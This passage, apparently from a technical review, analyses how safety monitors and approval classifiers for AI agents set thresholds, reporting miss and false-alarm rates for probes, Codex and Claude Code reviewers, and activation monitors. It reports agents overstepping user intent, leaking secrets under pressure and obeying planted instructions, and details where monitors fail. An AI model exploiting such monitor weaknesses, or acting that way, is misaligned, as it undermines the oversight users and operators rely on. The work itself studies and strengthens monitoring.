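Researchers who study human perception have long known that a yes/no answer depends on both what observers can see and how willing they are to say yes. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, write that most laboratories prefer forced choice for this reason, although some critics doubt that it is wholly free of bias. In their model, observers with the same sensitivity (d′ = 1) detect 17%, 39% or 77% of signals, depending on whether they accept false alarms on 2.5%, 10% or 40% of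 blank trials. Qwen and LFM differ in much the same way, in how readily they say yes.

### Order that exists only within a pair

If R is higher than AUROC, the model orders scenes better within pairs than across them. Suppose a second request, also with one safe and one unsafe photograph, gets scores of 40% and 80%, while the train pair's scores are 8.5% and 26.9%. Both pairs are in the right order, so R is 100%. But the second pair's safe scene scores higher than the train pair's unsafe scene, so only three of the four safe-unsafe comparisons are correct, which gives an AUROC of 0.75, and no single threshold can label all four scenes correctly.

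This happens when a request raises or lowers the scores of all its scenes together, as the type of action could in the third section's example of database commands and emails. A monitor usually sees one action at a time, with no harmless counterpart to compare it with, so correct ranking within pairs doesn't help it.

Comparing scores within the same situation can recover some of the lost accuracy. Another benchmark, VSCBench, has three safe and three unsafe photographs for each request. Barrios and Barrios set the cut for each photograph at the average score of the six, which raised balanced accuracy, averaged over the fourteen models, from 67.8% at the models' own cuts to 77.2%. To check how much of the gain came from having balanced groups of six, they shuffled the photographs across requests, and balanced accuracy was then 70.3%. Subtracting each request's average from its scores also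 raised AUROC from 0.749 to 0.834. However, the method needs both safe and unsafe examples of the same situation. An agent's log of one kind of action may contain only harmless examples, and a cut at their average would then flag some of them.

The split between the three parts varies from benchmark to benchmark. These are medians over the fourteen models, in points:

| Benchmark | Cut | Overlap | Within pairs |
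|---|---|---|---|
| MSSBench chat | 4.1 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| MSSBench embodied (simulated household scenes) | 4.6 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| VSCBench | 1.7 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| ASIMOV (robot safety) | 3.9 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| HoliSafe (one image, two requests) | 5.3 | 5.5 | 7.3 |

On VSCBench, the models' own cutoffs are already close to the best shared cutoff, so tuning a single cutoff would gain little. On MSSBench chat, 12 of the 14 models ranked scenes by danger better than they labelled them, by more than sampling error explains. Ten still did after Barrios and Barrios subtracted the gap expected from each model's AUROC.

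### A cut at the batch average

A team without labels can set the threshold at the batch's average score. If a model's scores are all too low by the same amount, the average falls by that amount too, and so does the threshold. This method raised accuracy on MSSBench chat from 69.8% to 76.9% for Qwen and from 72.8% to 79.0% for LFM. Those gains are 77% and 99%, respectively, of what the best shared threshold could add.

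Those results depend on a batch in which half the scenes are unsafe. Barrios and Barrios built batches of 128 scenes with different shares of unsafe ones and looked at the nine models with an AUROC above 0.70. The batch average recovered a median of 65.9% of the part due to the cut when half the scenes were unsafe, but 30.8% when one in ten were. The figure fell from 70.4% to 26.9% on HoliSafe and from 18.0% to −9.9% on VSCBench, where the negative value means the models would have done better with their own cuts.

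This happens because a cut at the batch average flags roughly half of any batch as unsafe. If ten of 100 scenes are unsafe and the cut flags 50, at least 40 of the 90 safe scenes are false alarms, so balanced accuracy cannot exceed 77.8%. In a batch of only unsafe scenes, LFM's cut flagged just 61.4%. The quantile cut in the second section has the same weakness.

Harm is even rarer among an agent's actions. In the thousand-action example, the average of scorer 1's log-odds falls between groups A and B, so using that average as the threshold sends 300 actions to review instead of 100. The total cost rises from 270 to 370, even though scorer 1 is perfectly calibrated.

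Labelled cases make the threshold more stable. Barrios and Barrios averaged the rescaled scores of Qwen and LFM and set the threshold so that about 10% of the unsafe scenes in a labelled sample fell below it. The share of unsafe scenes missed then stayed near 10% whatever the mix of safe and unsafe scenes, because the threshold depends only on how unsafe scenes score. But it also flagged many safe scenes, about 35% on MSSBench chat and about 80% on MSSBench embodied.

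### Image size as a shortcut

MSSBench chat has a serious flaw because its unsafe photographs tend to be larger than its safe ones. The safe photographs come from COCO, a standard image collection, and the unsafe ones from the web. A rule based only on size, which labels a photograph unsafe if its longest side is over 640 pixels, is correct in 82.3% of cases. Barrios and Barrios also tested seven commercial models, and only Claude Opus 5.5, at 88.4%, clearly beat the rule. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 74.2% and GPT-6 Luna 65.8%.

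A model could therefore appear to rank danger well by ranking image sizes instead, but the two best rankers don't seem to have done this. When Barrios and Barrios padded every image to the same square format, Qwen's AUROC fell only from 0.859 to 0.846 and LFM's from 0.860 to 0.853, and ranking remained better than labelling by about the same margin.

They also selected 88 pairs with images of similar size, on which the size rule does no better than chance. Thirteen of the 14 models still ranked these pairs better than they labelled them. But when the cut was chosen on one half of the pairs and tested on the other, the part of this gap due to the cut was not clearly above zero for any model. With only 88 pairs, that may be noise, but it means the 32% to 45% figure rests on the flawed full set.

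Some of the benchmark's labels may be wrong. One person, who could not see the labels, checked 20 of the "offensive" situations labelled unsafe and saw danger in only four. HoliSafe has a different problem, because for seven of the fourteen models the request alone ranked the cases better than the request and image together.

It's also unclear how far the results carry over to larger models. The commercial models returned labels without scores, so nobody could compute their AUROC. Five of them gave both scenes in a pair the same label in 196 to 366 of the 600 pairs, and rarely got both scenes wrong. A misplaced threshold could explain this pattern, but so could an inability to distinguish the two scenes.

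### The same model doing a different job

A better threshold helps only if something acts on the score. Barrios and Barrios gave Qwen and LFM the plain requests from 150 chat pairs, with no instruction about safety, and had three other models judge whether each answer warned of any risk. Qwen warned in 55.3% of the unsafe scenes and 45.3% of the safe ones, while LFM warned in 24.7% of the unsafe scenes and 26.0% of the safe ones. Yet the scores of both models ranked at least 92% of these pairs correctly. In the train example, both models explained shutter speeds and neither mentioned the track.

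Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, report a purer case of a score that ranks well but has a useless cut, this time in agents that use tools. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe's score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and the probe labels an action prohibited or permitted depending on which side of a fixed cut the score falls. Chen and colleagues trained the probe on activations recorded while a model judged whether to allow or block a proposed tool call. They then applied it, with its weights frozen, to activations recorded while the same model was choosing its next tool call.

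| Model | AUROC | Balanced accuracy, original cut | Balanced accuracy, cut reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.972 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.997 | 0.521 | 0.924 |

When the ranking is perfect, a cut has a balanced accuracy of 0.500 only if all the scores fall on the same side of it. The move from judging to acting must have shifted all the scores together past the cut without changing their order. As an escalation monitor, this probe would have sent either every action to a human or none.

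In the decomposition, the whole loss comes from the position of the cut, which takes very little data to correct. In each of five test rounds, Chen and colleagues reset the cut using 24 labelled activations from 12 scenarios, then measured the result on 96 activations from 48 others. Qwen scored 0.972 rather than the 1.000 that a perfect cut would give, presumably because 24 examples locate the gap between the two groups only roughly. Stretching the scores as well as shifting them gave 0.958 for Qwen and 0.938 for Mistral, about the same as moving the cut alone.

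The test was easy in two ways. Chen and colleagues chose the results in the table as representative, each from one layer of the network, and the test scenarios were of a familiar kind. On unfamiliar kinds of action, the ranking would probably be worse, and a cutoff reset on 24 examples would be less reliable.

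## Scoring a coding agent's proposed actions from 0 to 100

The probe at the end of the previous section ranked actions almost perfectly, and 24 labelled examples were enough to correct its threshold. In Turan's study, a guard for coding agents scores at least one dangerous action lower than almost every safe one, and moving the threshold can't fix that ranking.

Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deploying to a staging server, and labelled them by hand. Most are deliberately hard: 54 are ambiguous, 23 are disguised or hostile (for example, an encoded deletion command), and 12 look alarming but are harmless. Fixed rules score the clear cases, and Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, gives each of the others a whole number from 0 to 100. Actions that score below the threshold run, and the rest go to a human.

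These are the labels and the cost of each decision:

| Label | Actions | Cost if it runs | Cost if a human reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 42 | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 52 | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 31 | 50 | 1 |

Letting everything run would cost 52 × 5 + 31 × 50 = 1,810. Sending everything to a human would cost 42 + 31 = 73. (The table charges nothing for reviewing an action that needs approval, although that review takes as long as any other. Elkan objected to this kind of entry.)

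### The sweep over cuts

Turan tried each cut and counted the dangerous actions (those in the last two classes) that ran and the safe actions that went to a human. Catching every dangerous action means escalating about 100% of the safe ones. A cut of 10 still sends 88% of the safe actions to a human, and a cut of 35 sends 26%. For Haiku's scores, the cut with the lowest loss is 0, which escalates everything. For scores from Claude Sonnet, a larger model, it is 10, which lets a few actions run.

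The costs indicate roughly which dangerous actions must score below these cuts. A cut at 35 lets 31 of the 42 safe actions run, which lowers the total cost by 31 compared with escalating everything. The total cost is still no lower than if everything were escalated, so the dangerous actions that score below 35 must add at least 31. One action from the blocked class or seven that need approval would be enough.

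Recalibration that preserves the order of the scores cannot help here, because any threshold on the new scale splits the actions exactly as some threshold on the old scale did. To catch every dangerous action, the threshold must be no higher than the lowest score any of them receives. If that score is below those of nearly all the safe actions, nearly all the safe actions go to a human, even if the new scores match observed frequencies perfectly. Sending fewer safe actions to a human without missing a dangerous one requires a scorer that ranks the actions differently.

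Haiku ranks the actions fairly well overall. Turan measures this with the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. Coverage is the share of all actions that run without review, and risk is the share of those that are dangerous, so a lower AURC is better. Haiku's AURC is 0.374. Since only a third of the sample is safe, even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 0.30, and a random one would have about 0.66. If, after some order-preserving rescaling, the safe and dangerous scores follow two bell curves of equal width, 0.374 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.88. This estimate is crude but close to the AUROC of scorer 1 in the first section, for which a cut of 0.10 worked well.

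The threshold needed for zero misses depends on one action out of 83, the lowest-scoring dangerous one, whereas AUROC averages over all of them. Sonnet's AURC of 0.351 is about 30% closer to a perfect ranking than Haiku's. Turan warns that disagreement over the labels could be as large as this gain.

### How much the 50:1 ratio and the sample decide

At these costs, escalating every action is almost certain to be the best policy. Compared with escalating everything, letting all 42 safe actions run saves 42, but letting just one blocked-class action run adds 49 (50 minus the 1 saved on review). No threshold can therefore beat full escalation if even one of the 31 blocked-class actions scores below it.

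If a missed blocked-class action has a cost of 10, the 42 safe actions would outweigh four such misses. If exactly one blocked-class action makes the total cost too high at a cut of 35, that cut becomes the better choice once a miss costs less than 32. Turan attributes the collapse to the cost ratio but keeps the ratio fixed throughout, so readers don't know which cut would have the lowest total cost at 20:1 or 10:1.

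The sample matters at least as much, because 66% of its actions are dangerous. In OpenAI's illustrative Codex snapshot, the reviewing agent denied 7 of the 720 actions that reached it. If 10 of 1,000 actions should be blocked and the rest are safe, then under Turan's costs, having no guard would cost 500 and escalating every action would cost 1,000. The two would cost the same if 2% of actions should be blocked.

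Real traffic would also contain many clearly safe actions, which the fixed rules would presumably score near zero, so the false-alarm rates would fall too. The 125 cases show that this guard can't be trusted to decide hard cases by itself, but they can't be used to choose a threshold for ordinary work.

Turan also simulated a reviewer who grows less reliable as the number of reviews increases. Under that assumption, escalating 64% to 72% of the actions let less danger through than escalating all of them.

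### Whose harm rate?

Turan tuned a cut and computed no ECE. Computing one would first require deciding what the scores should match.

The labels are Turan's own judgments. To see how much they depend on the labeler, Turan had a language model label the same actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic reviewer and a strict compliance officer. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.52 across the three roles. The pragmatic role labeled 87 actions safe and the cautious role 45, compared with Turan's 42.

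The base rate of danger is therefore 66% by Turan's labels and 30% by the pragmatic reviewer's. Scores perfectly calibrated to Turan's labels would average 0.66, so their ECE against the pragmatic reviewer's would be at least 0.36. This kind of disagreement affects ranking less. Turan found that the reviewers differed mainly in how much risk they tolerate, and reviewers who order the actions alike but disagree about which are dangerous can use the same score with different thresholds.

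A "harm rate" could mean the share of reviewers who would want to stop an action. Measuring that share takes many more than three reviewers per action, because three can give only four possible values. "Harm rate" could also mean how often similar actions do damage. Measuring that requires labels based on outcomes, but when a reviewer blocks an action, there is no outcome to label.

Turan's table assigns different penalties to the two kinds of danger, so even an agreed probability of danger isn't enough to decide whether an action should go to a human. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If the danger is the kind that should be blocked, the average penalty is 5 for letting the action run and 1 for reviewing it, so it should go to a human. If the danger is the kind that only needs approval, the average penalty is 0.5 for letting it run and 0.9 for reviewing it, so it should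 run. The threshold for review is 2% for the first kind and 17% for the second, so a single score can't determine the right decision for both.

Labellers agree more when a written rule defines the label. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested a deployed coding agent on vague requests such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". They derived the permitted targets mechanically from the owner, ticket number and environment. A language model then labelled each of the agent's actions. A human who checked 50 of those labels agreed with 44, a kappa of 0.82. That is not strictly comparable with Turan's figure, because both labellers followed the same rule. But it suggests that much of the disagreement over "risky" comes from the lack of a written rule.

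### A calibrated scorer whose cuts hardly matter

In *NEXUS*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) measured calibration. Their monitor reads an agent's whole plan, an ordered list of tool calls with their arguments and permissions, before any of it runs. It checks the plan against nine fixed rules and scans it for passwords, sensitive files and suspicious addresses. A logistic regression on nine features, such as the number of steps and whether any is irreversible, also gives the plan a risk score from 0 to 1. The monitor then allows the plan, blocks it, asks the user to confirm, or sends it back for revision.

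Platt scaling lowered the score's ECE from 0.085 to 0.013 and its Brier score from 0.051 to 0.041. The test set had only 128 cases, 103 of them unsafe, and the ECE used 15 bins, which leaves fewer than nine cases per bin on average. Because the test set is so small, and all its cases are synthetic and come from the same nine templates as the training data, the ECE of 0.013 doesn't predict much about calibration on real plans.

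The score affects the decision in two cases. If a plan has exactly one critical violation, a score of at least 0.75 blocks it and a lower score sends it to the user. If a plan has no violations, a score of at least 0.70 sends it to the user. Hossain and colleagues compared these default thresholds with the best pair on their validation data, 0.30 and 0.10. They report an identical F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged plans that are unsafe, for both pairs, though an appendix gives 0.949 and 0.953. The detection rate was 94.2% at every pair of thresholds they tried, because the rules had already flagged the detected plans.

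Using the score changed the response to 35 plans from "confirm" to "block", correctly each time by the benchmark's labels. This raised the share of plans with exactly the right response from 36.7% to 64.1%. The gain came from the score's ranking of the plans rather than from calibration, because Platt scaling preserves order and the uncalibrated score would have made the same 35 changes with a suitably adjusted threshold.

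Calibration would have mattered if someone had calculated the thresholds from the losses assigned to each kind of error. Hossain and colleagues did define a loss with separate weights for unsafe plans that run and safe plans that don't. All 25 combinations of weights they tried gave the same thresholds, because moving the thresholds did not change the number of plans in either group.

Some of the figures are also less impressive, or less consistent, than they look. Flagging all 128 plans would give an F1 of 0.892. Used alone with a threshold of 0.70, the risk score caught only 38% of the unsafe plans, so the other 64 scored below 0.70. Those 64 alone would make the Brier score at least 0.045, which is above the reported 0.041, so the 38% catch rate and the reported Brier score can't describe the same scores.

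NEXUS did worst on AgentHarm, an outside benchmark that pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that use the same tools. Its F1 there was 0.591, below the 0.667 that flagging everything would have given. The monitor receives the plan without the user's request, so nothing in its input distinguishes the harmful case in a pair from the harmless one, and better calibration could not have fixed this.

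### Cuts that designers choose

In many agent systems, a designer picks a round number as the threshold instead of deriving it from labelled data or the consequences of errors. The first version of Codex's automatic reviewer, in *Add guardian approval MVP*, had a model return a risk level (low, medium or high), a score from 0 to 100, a rationale and supporting evidence. The program approved the action if the score was below 80, which a comment in the code describes as approving only low-risk and medium-risk actions. If the review failed or took more than 90 seconds, the program set the score to 100 and denied the action.

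An escalation threshold of 80 makes no sense as a probability of harm. An action with a 79% chance of harm would run without review, which is right only if a review is about four fifths as bad as the harm it prevents. The threshold works as a label for the top band of a severity scale, and its error rates depend on how often the model gives scores above 80.

OpenAI soon moved away from a single number. Vaughan's *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (2026) reports that by April the reviewer returned separate fields for risk, authorisation and outcome. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and also high-risk ones if the user has authorised them clearly enough, so a dangerous command can now run if the user asked for it by name.

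*Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, Cisco, 2025) proposes sending a task to a security officer if its risk score exceeds 8.0 out of 10 or if the model's estimate of its own uncertainty, from 0 to 1, exceeds 0.6. Each tool has a fixed risk score, and a task gets the highest score among its tools. In the paper's example, isolating a compromised database requires a firewall change (9.5) and a restore from backup (7.0), so the task scores 9.5 and goes to the officer. A task that only restored the backup would score 7.0 and run without review, unless the model's uncertainty exceeded 0.6.

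Fleming and colleagues offer these thresholds as examples and leave calibration to future work. Calibration would matter for the uncertainty threshold of 0.6. They want the uncertainty score to reflect the chance that the plan is wrong, so if the score were calibrated, plans scoring between 0.5 and 0.6 would run even though they are more likely wrong than right.

Some designs add scores up, so the sizes of the scores have to be meaningful as well as their order, though the scores don't have to be probabilities. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) combines fixed rules and a language model's rating into a score for each step of an agent's work, and counts every step against one shared budget. Before a step, the system samples possible outcomes and checks whether a weighted average of the worst ones fits into the remaining budget. If the budget is 5.5, two steps that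 score 3 each exceed it, and a single step that scores 5 doesn't. Squaring every score and the budget keeps the order of the single values, but the two steps now add up to 18, the single step scores 25 and the budget is 30.25, so both fit.

### Error rates for automatic approval

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a deployed classifier that decides whether a coding agent's command may run. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first one flags. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone had a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, and the two stages together had 0.4%. Adding the second stage also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The 17% is nine misses out of 52, which is compatible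 with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

The second stage removes false alarms on 8.1% of harmless calls but misses another 10% or so of dangerous ones. Whether it is worth having depends on the base rate of dangerous calls and on how much worse a missed harm is than a false alarm. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage is worth having unless a missed harm is more than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. Turan's ratio of 50:1 is far below that, so it would favour the second stage.

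Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds a miss rate on simulated attacks by outside testers, which fell from 12% to 7% after changes to the classifier. For Codex, Trębacz and colleagues report detection rates on synthetic cases, and an approval rate of 99.1% on real requests to leave the sandbox. That approval rate caps the false-alarm rate at roughly 0.9%. The published figures, together with the independent test by Ji and colleagues, are:

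| Source | Dangerous cases | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 52 real overeager actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic | Simulated attacks, after changes | 7% | not given |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | at most about 0.9% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic planted instructions | 0.7% | at most about 0.9% |
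| Ji and colleagues | 142 unauthorised actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The first and last rows describe the same product. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so their 81% miss rate doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary work. Of the 115 misses, 51 were file edits, which the system allows without consulting the classifier, so no score threshold could have stopped them.

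The rest is a failure of discrimination. Among the 160 actions that the classifier did judge, it blocked 27 of 91 unauthorised ones (30%) and 22 of 69 authorised ones (32%). On these cases it did no better than a coin. When the request concerned a production system instead of a development one, the share of unauthorised actions blocked rose from 12% to 25%, and the share of authorised actions blocked rose from 9% to 35%. The classifier became more cautious without getting better at telling the two apart, much as if someone had lowered its cut. (The comparison is exploratory, because different tasks dominate different cells.)

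Anthropic's account of its own misses fits this. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier recognised the danger, such as overwriting a shared branch, but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, does not authorise overwriting a shared branch. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests this by giving guards the same operation with different permissions. Two of the eight set-ups it tried made no mistakes on 160 test inputs, while one that relied on content-safety labels allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. A score for how dangerous a command looks is the same whether or not the user authorised the command, so it cannot rank the forbidden version above the permitted one.

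Escalation also helps only if the reviewer stops the harmful actions that the score flags. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they believed was an ordinary coding study, and replaced one approval prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier would have blocked 89%. The testers had no code of their own at stake, so people reviewing their own code might be more careful. But if a reviewer catches only 13.6% of harmful actions, the rule c/(rL) from the first section raises the escalation threshold from 0.10 to 0.74. Below that threshold, a review costs more than the harm it is expected to prevent.

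## Agent alarms with a fixed false-alarm budget

Anthropic built its classifier first and then measured how often it blocks harmless tool calls. A team can also set a limit on that rate first. For example, it can decide that at most 5% of harmless cases may raise an alarm, score a sample of cases it knows to be harmless, and set the threshold so that no more than 5% of them score higher. The team doesn't need probabilities or estimates of how bad each kind of error is.

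Of the thousand actions in the first section, 943 are harmless, so a 5% budget allows 47 false alarms. Group D contains 4 harmless actions and group C contains 56, so reviewing both would exceed the budget with 60 false alarms. Only the 20 actions in group D go to review, and they include 16 of the 57 harmful ones. A 10% budget allows 94 false alarms, so group C can be reviewed too, which raises the number of harmful actions caught to 40. Scorers 1 to 4 all give these results.

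The false-alarm budget doesn't account for the losses from errors. If a review counts as a loss of 1 and a missed harm as a loss of 10, the total loss is 430 with the 5% budget and 270 with the 10% budget. The 5% budget does worse because it lets group C run, and 30% of that group's actions are harmful. A team that knows its losses and has calibrated scores would do better with a threshold of c/L.

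The false-alarm rate depends only on how harmless cases score, so it stays the same when harm becomes rarer or more common, but the share of alarms that are real changes. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example in which 2% of cases are attacks. A detector with an AUROC of 0.879 and a threshold set to catch 80% of attacks raised 12.2 false alarms for every true one. If it did catch 80%, its false-alarm rate was about 20%. Even with a 5% false-alarm budget and the same detection rate, 1,000 cases would produce 49 false alarms and 16 true ones.

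The rule requires harmful cases to score higher than nearly all harmless ones, because the top few percent of harmless scores determine the threshold, but it doesn't require calibrated scores. The team also needs enough harmless examples to estimate that threshold, and the distribution of harmless scores has to stay the same after deployment.

### How many harmless examples a cut needs

Statisticians call this approach Neyman-Pearson classification. The obvious method is to pick the lowest threshold at which no more than 5% of the harmless cases in a sample raise an alarm. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this on 1,000 simulated datasets, and about half of the thresholds had a true false-alarm rate above 5%. This happens because the top 5% of harmless scores in a sample starts a little too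 low about as often as a little too high.

A safer cut sits higher, and the highest one that a sample can supply is its top harmless score. Let α be the budget, and let q be the score that exactly a share α of all harmless cases exceed. A cut at the top of the sample breaks the budget only if it lies below q, and for that to happen all n sampled scores must lie below q. Each does so with probability 1 − α. If the cases are independent, the chance of a broken budget is therefore (1 − α)ⁿ. Keeping that chance at or below δ requires

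n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For a 5% budget at 95% confidence, both α and δ are 0.05. Since 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.0485, the minimum is 59 independent harmless cases. A 10% budget needs 29 and a 1% budget needs 299. (The paper by Tong and colleagues prints 45 for the 10% budget at 95% confidence and 29 for the 5% budget at 90%, but its own formula gives these two numbers the other way round.)

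With fewer harmless cases, no threshold can guarantee that false alarms stay within the budget. Adding cases lets the threshold move down the list of harmless scores, where it can catch more harm. The guarantee doesn't cover how much harm the threshold will catch, which depends on where the harmful cases score.

The same method can cap missed harms instead of false alarms. Tong and colleagues give medical examples in which the error to avoid is telling a cancer patient that they are healthy. To guarantee with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of harmful actions are missed, the team needs 59 independent harmful examples. These are much harder to find than harmless ones, and Anthropic had only 52 real overeager actions.

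### Alarms add up over a run

A monitor usually scores every step of an agent's work, so a harmless run has many chances to raise an alarm. If each harmless step does so with probability p, independently of the others, a run of n steps raises at least one alarm with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each step has a 5% false-alarm rate and steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run is 22.6% over five steps, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty. Real steps are rarely independent, and without that assumption the chance over ten steps can be anywhere from 5%, if the false alarms always fall in the same runs, to 50%, if no run has more than one. The false-alarm rate per step therefore does not determine the rate per run, however many steps the team has tested.

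Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested a probe that reads an agent's activations before each model call and predicts whether that call will leak a secret. In each episode, the agent holds a secret, such as a deploy token, and another agent presses it for up to 20 rounds to give the secret away. Raghav set the alarm threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of calls in harmless control episodes. On test episodes with Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls (82%) and flagged 5.5% of calls in episodes where the agent never gave in.

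Those episodes had a median of 23 scored calls. If each call independently had a 5% chance of raising an alarm, about 69% of the episodes would have had at least one. The actual share was 59%, because alarms cluster in the same episodes.

Whether that is tolerable depends on what an alarm does. If it sends one call to a reviewer, reviewers must check 5.5% of calls. If it halts the agent, it stops 59% of harmless episodes. Raghav also tried a stricter threshold, which raised an alarm in only about 5% of harmless episodes but caught just 26% of the leaking ones. Even that result is optimistic, because Raghav chose the threshold on the test episodes. A threshold chosen on the training episodes raised an alarm in 29% of harmless test episodes.

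Anthropic avoids much of this problem by limiting how much each alarm disrupts a session. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 100 harmless calls to the classifier would have a 33% chance of at least one wrongful block if the errors were independent. After a block, the session continues and Claude is instructed to look for a safer route, so a false alarm typically causes one retry. The session goes to a human only after three refusals in a row or twenty in total.

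If an alarm stops the agent, the team has to set the cut using whole runs rather than individual steps. A run raises an alarm exactly when its highest step score exceeds the cut, so the team can record the highest score in each harmless run and apply the sample-size rule to those scores. Fifty-nine independent harmless runs are then enough to set a cut for a 5% budget, however the steps within each run depend on each other.

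### An audit of activation monitors

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, applied this method to monitors that read a model's activations, in four quite different settings:

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | One unit | Harmless units for setting the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether an input is high-stakes | An input | 69 |
| LASR | Whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request | A request | 372 |
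| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will carry out planted instructions | A case with ten attempts | 100 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a browser agent's task will fail | A task template | 23 |

Only AgentDojo involves an agent doing something harmful. In the other settings, "harmful" and "harmless" stand for the two outcomes the monitor tries to tell apart.

In each setting, Gao compared a monitor built on the visible text, one built on activations, and one that combines the two. Gao fitted the monitors on one part of the data, set thresholds on another part to keep the false-alarm rate within 5% or 10% with 95% confidence, and then tested the monitors without changing the thresholds. With AgentDojo's 100 harmless cases, the threshold is the second-highest harmless score for the 5% limit and the fifth-highest for the 10% limit. With the 69 inputs from Models Under Pressure, it is the highest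 score for the 5% limit and the third-highest for the 10% limit.

These are the main results, where "caught" is the share of harmful units that scored above the cut:

| Setting and monitor | AUROC | False alarms, 5% budget | Caught, 5% budget | False alarms, 10% budget | Caught, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, text | 0.940 | 0.3% | 37.8% | 5.0% | 66.6% |
| Models Under Pressure, combined | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
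| LASR, text | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61.3% | 11.8% | 74.1% |
| LASR, combined | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo, last-token activations | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| AgentDojo, combined | 0.799 | 0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| AgentDojo, averaged activations | 0.922 per attempt | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, activations | 0.874 | no cut | no cut | no cut | no cut |

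Despite an AUROC of 0.957, the combined monitor for Models Under Pressure missed more than a third of the high-stakes inputs at the 5% false-alarm budget. Part of the reason is that the sample had only 69 harmless inputs. The threshold had to be set at the highest of their scores, which gave a false-alarm rate of only 0.7%. At the next lower threshold, the monitor caught 74.2% of the high-stakes inputs with a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, still within the budget. More harmless examples would probably have improved the result without any change to the monitor.

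On LASR, which had 372 harmless requests, the scores themselves are the main limit on detection. When Gao removed the safety margin from the 5% cut, the activation monitor's detection rose only from 71.9% to 74.8%, so many refused requests score below the top few percent of accepted ones. Some LASR test requests also appear in the training data, but removing them changed little. The combined monitor's detection on the 762 unseen requests was 70.7%.

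Before setting the cuts, Gao had required a detection rate of at least 80% at both budgets, and neither setting met it. The 80% minimum is a project rule, and a team that would otherwise have no monitor might be glad to catch 64% of the dangerous inputs with under 1% false alarms. Adding activations to the text monitor for Models Under Pressure raised AUROC by less than 0.02 but raised detection at the 5% budget from 37.8% to 64.2%.

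### None of 38 unsafe cases

AgentDojo is a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the results an agent gets from its tools. Gao ran each test case ten times with a small agent model, Qwen2.5-7B. The monitor scored each attempt just after the agent received the planted text, before its next action. A case counted as a false alarm if any of its harmless attempts scored above the threshold, and as a detection if any of its unsafe attempts did. Of the 82 test cases, 75 had at least one harmless attempt and 38 had at least one unsafe one, so 31 counted toward both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate.

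The monitor that averages activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the 5% cut it caught none of the 38 unsafe cases. The contrast is real but smaller than it looks, because the AUROC is calculated over single attempts, while the detection rate is calculated over cases, each scored by its highest-scoring attempt. Gao had also named this monitor in advance as a secondary analysis. The two activation-based monitors in the main analysis had AUROCs of about 0.80 when calculated by case, and they caught one and two of the 38 unsafe cases.

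Those are poor results even for an AUROC of 0.80. If harmless and unsafe scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold at the second-highest of 100 harmless scores would catch about 19% of the unsafe cases. But with only 38 unsafe cases, catching none is compatible with a true detection rate as high as 9%, and catching two is compatible with a rate of nearly 18%. Gao set a minimum of 40 unsafe cases beforehand and labels the result as having insufficient support.

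The results also depend heavily on treating ten attempts as one unit. When Gao recomputed them using only the first attempt at each case, with new cuts, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% budget. With all ten attempts, it caught 2 of 38. Ten attempts give each harmless case ten chances to produce an unusually high score, which raises the cut. That may be the right test for a system that retries failed tasks, but most deployed agents run a task once, and the ten-attempt result at the 5% budget does not estimate how well a monitor would work for them.

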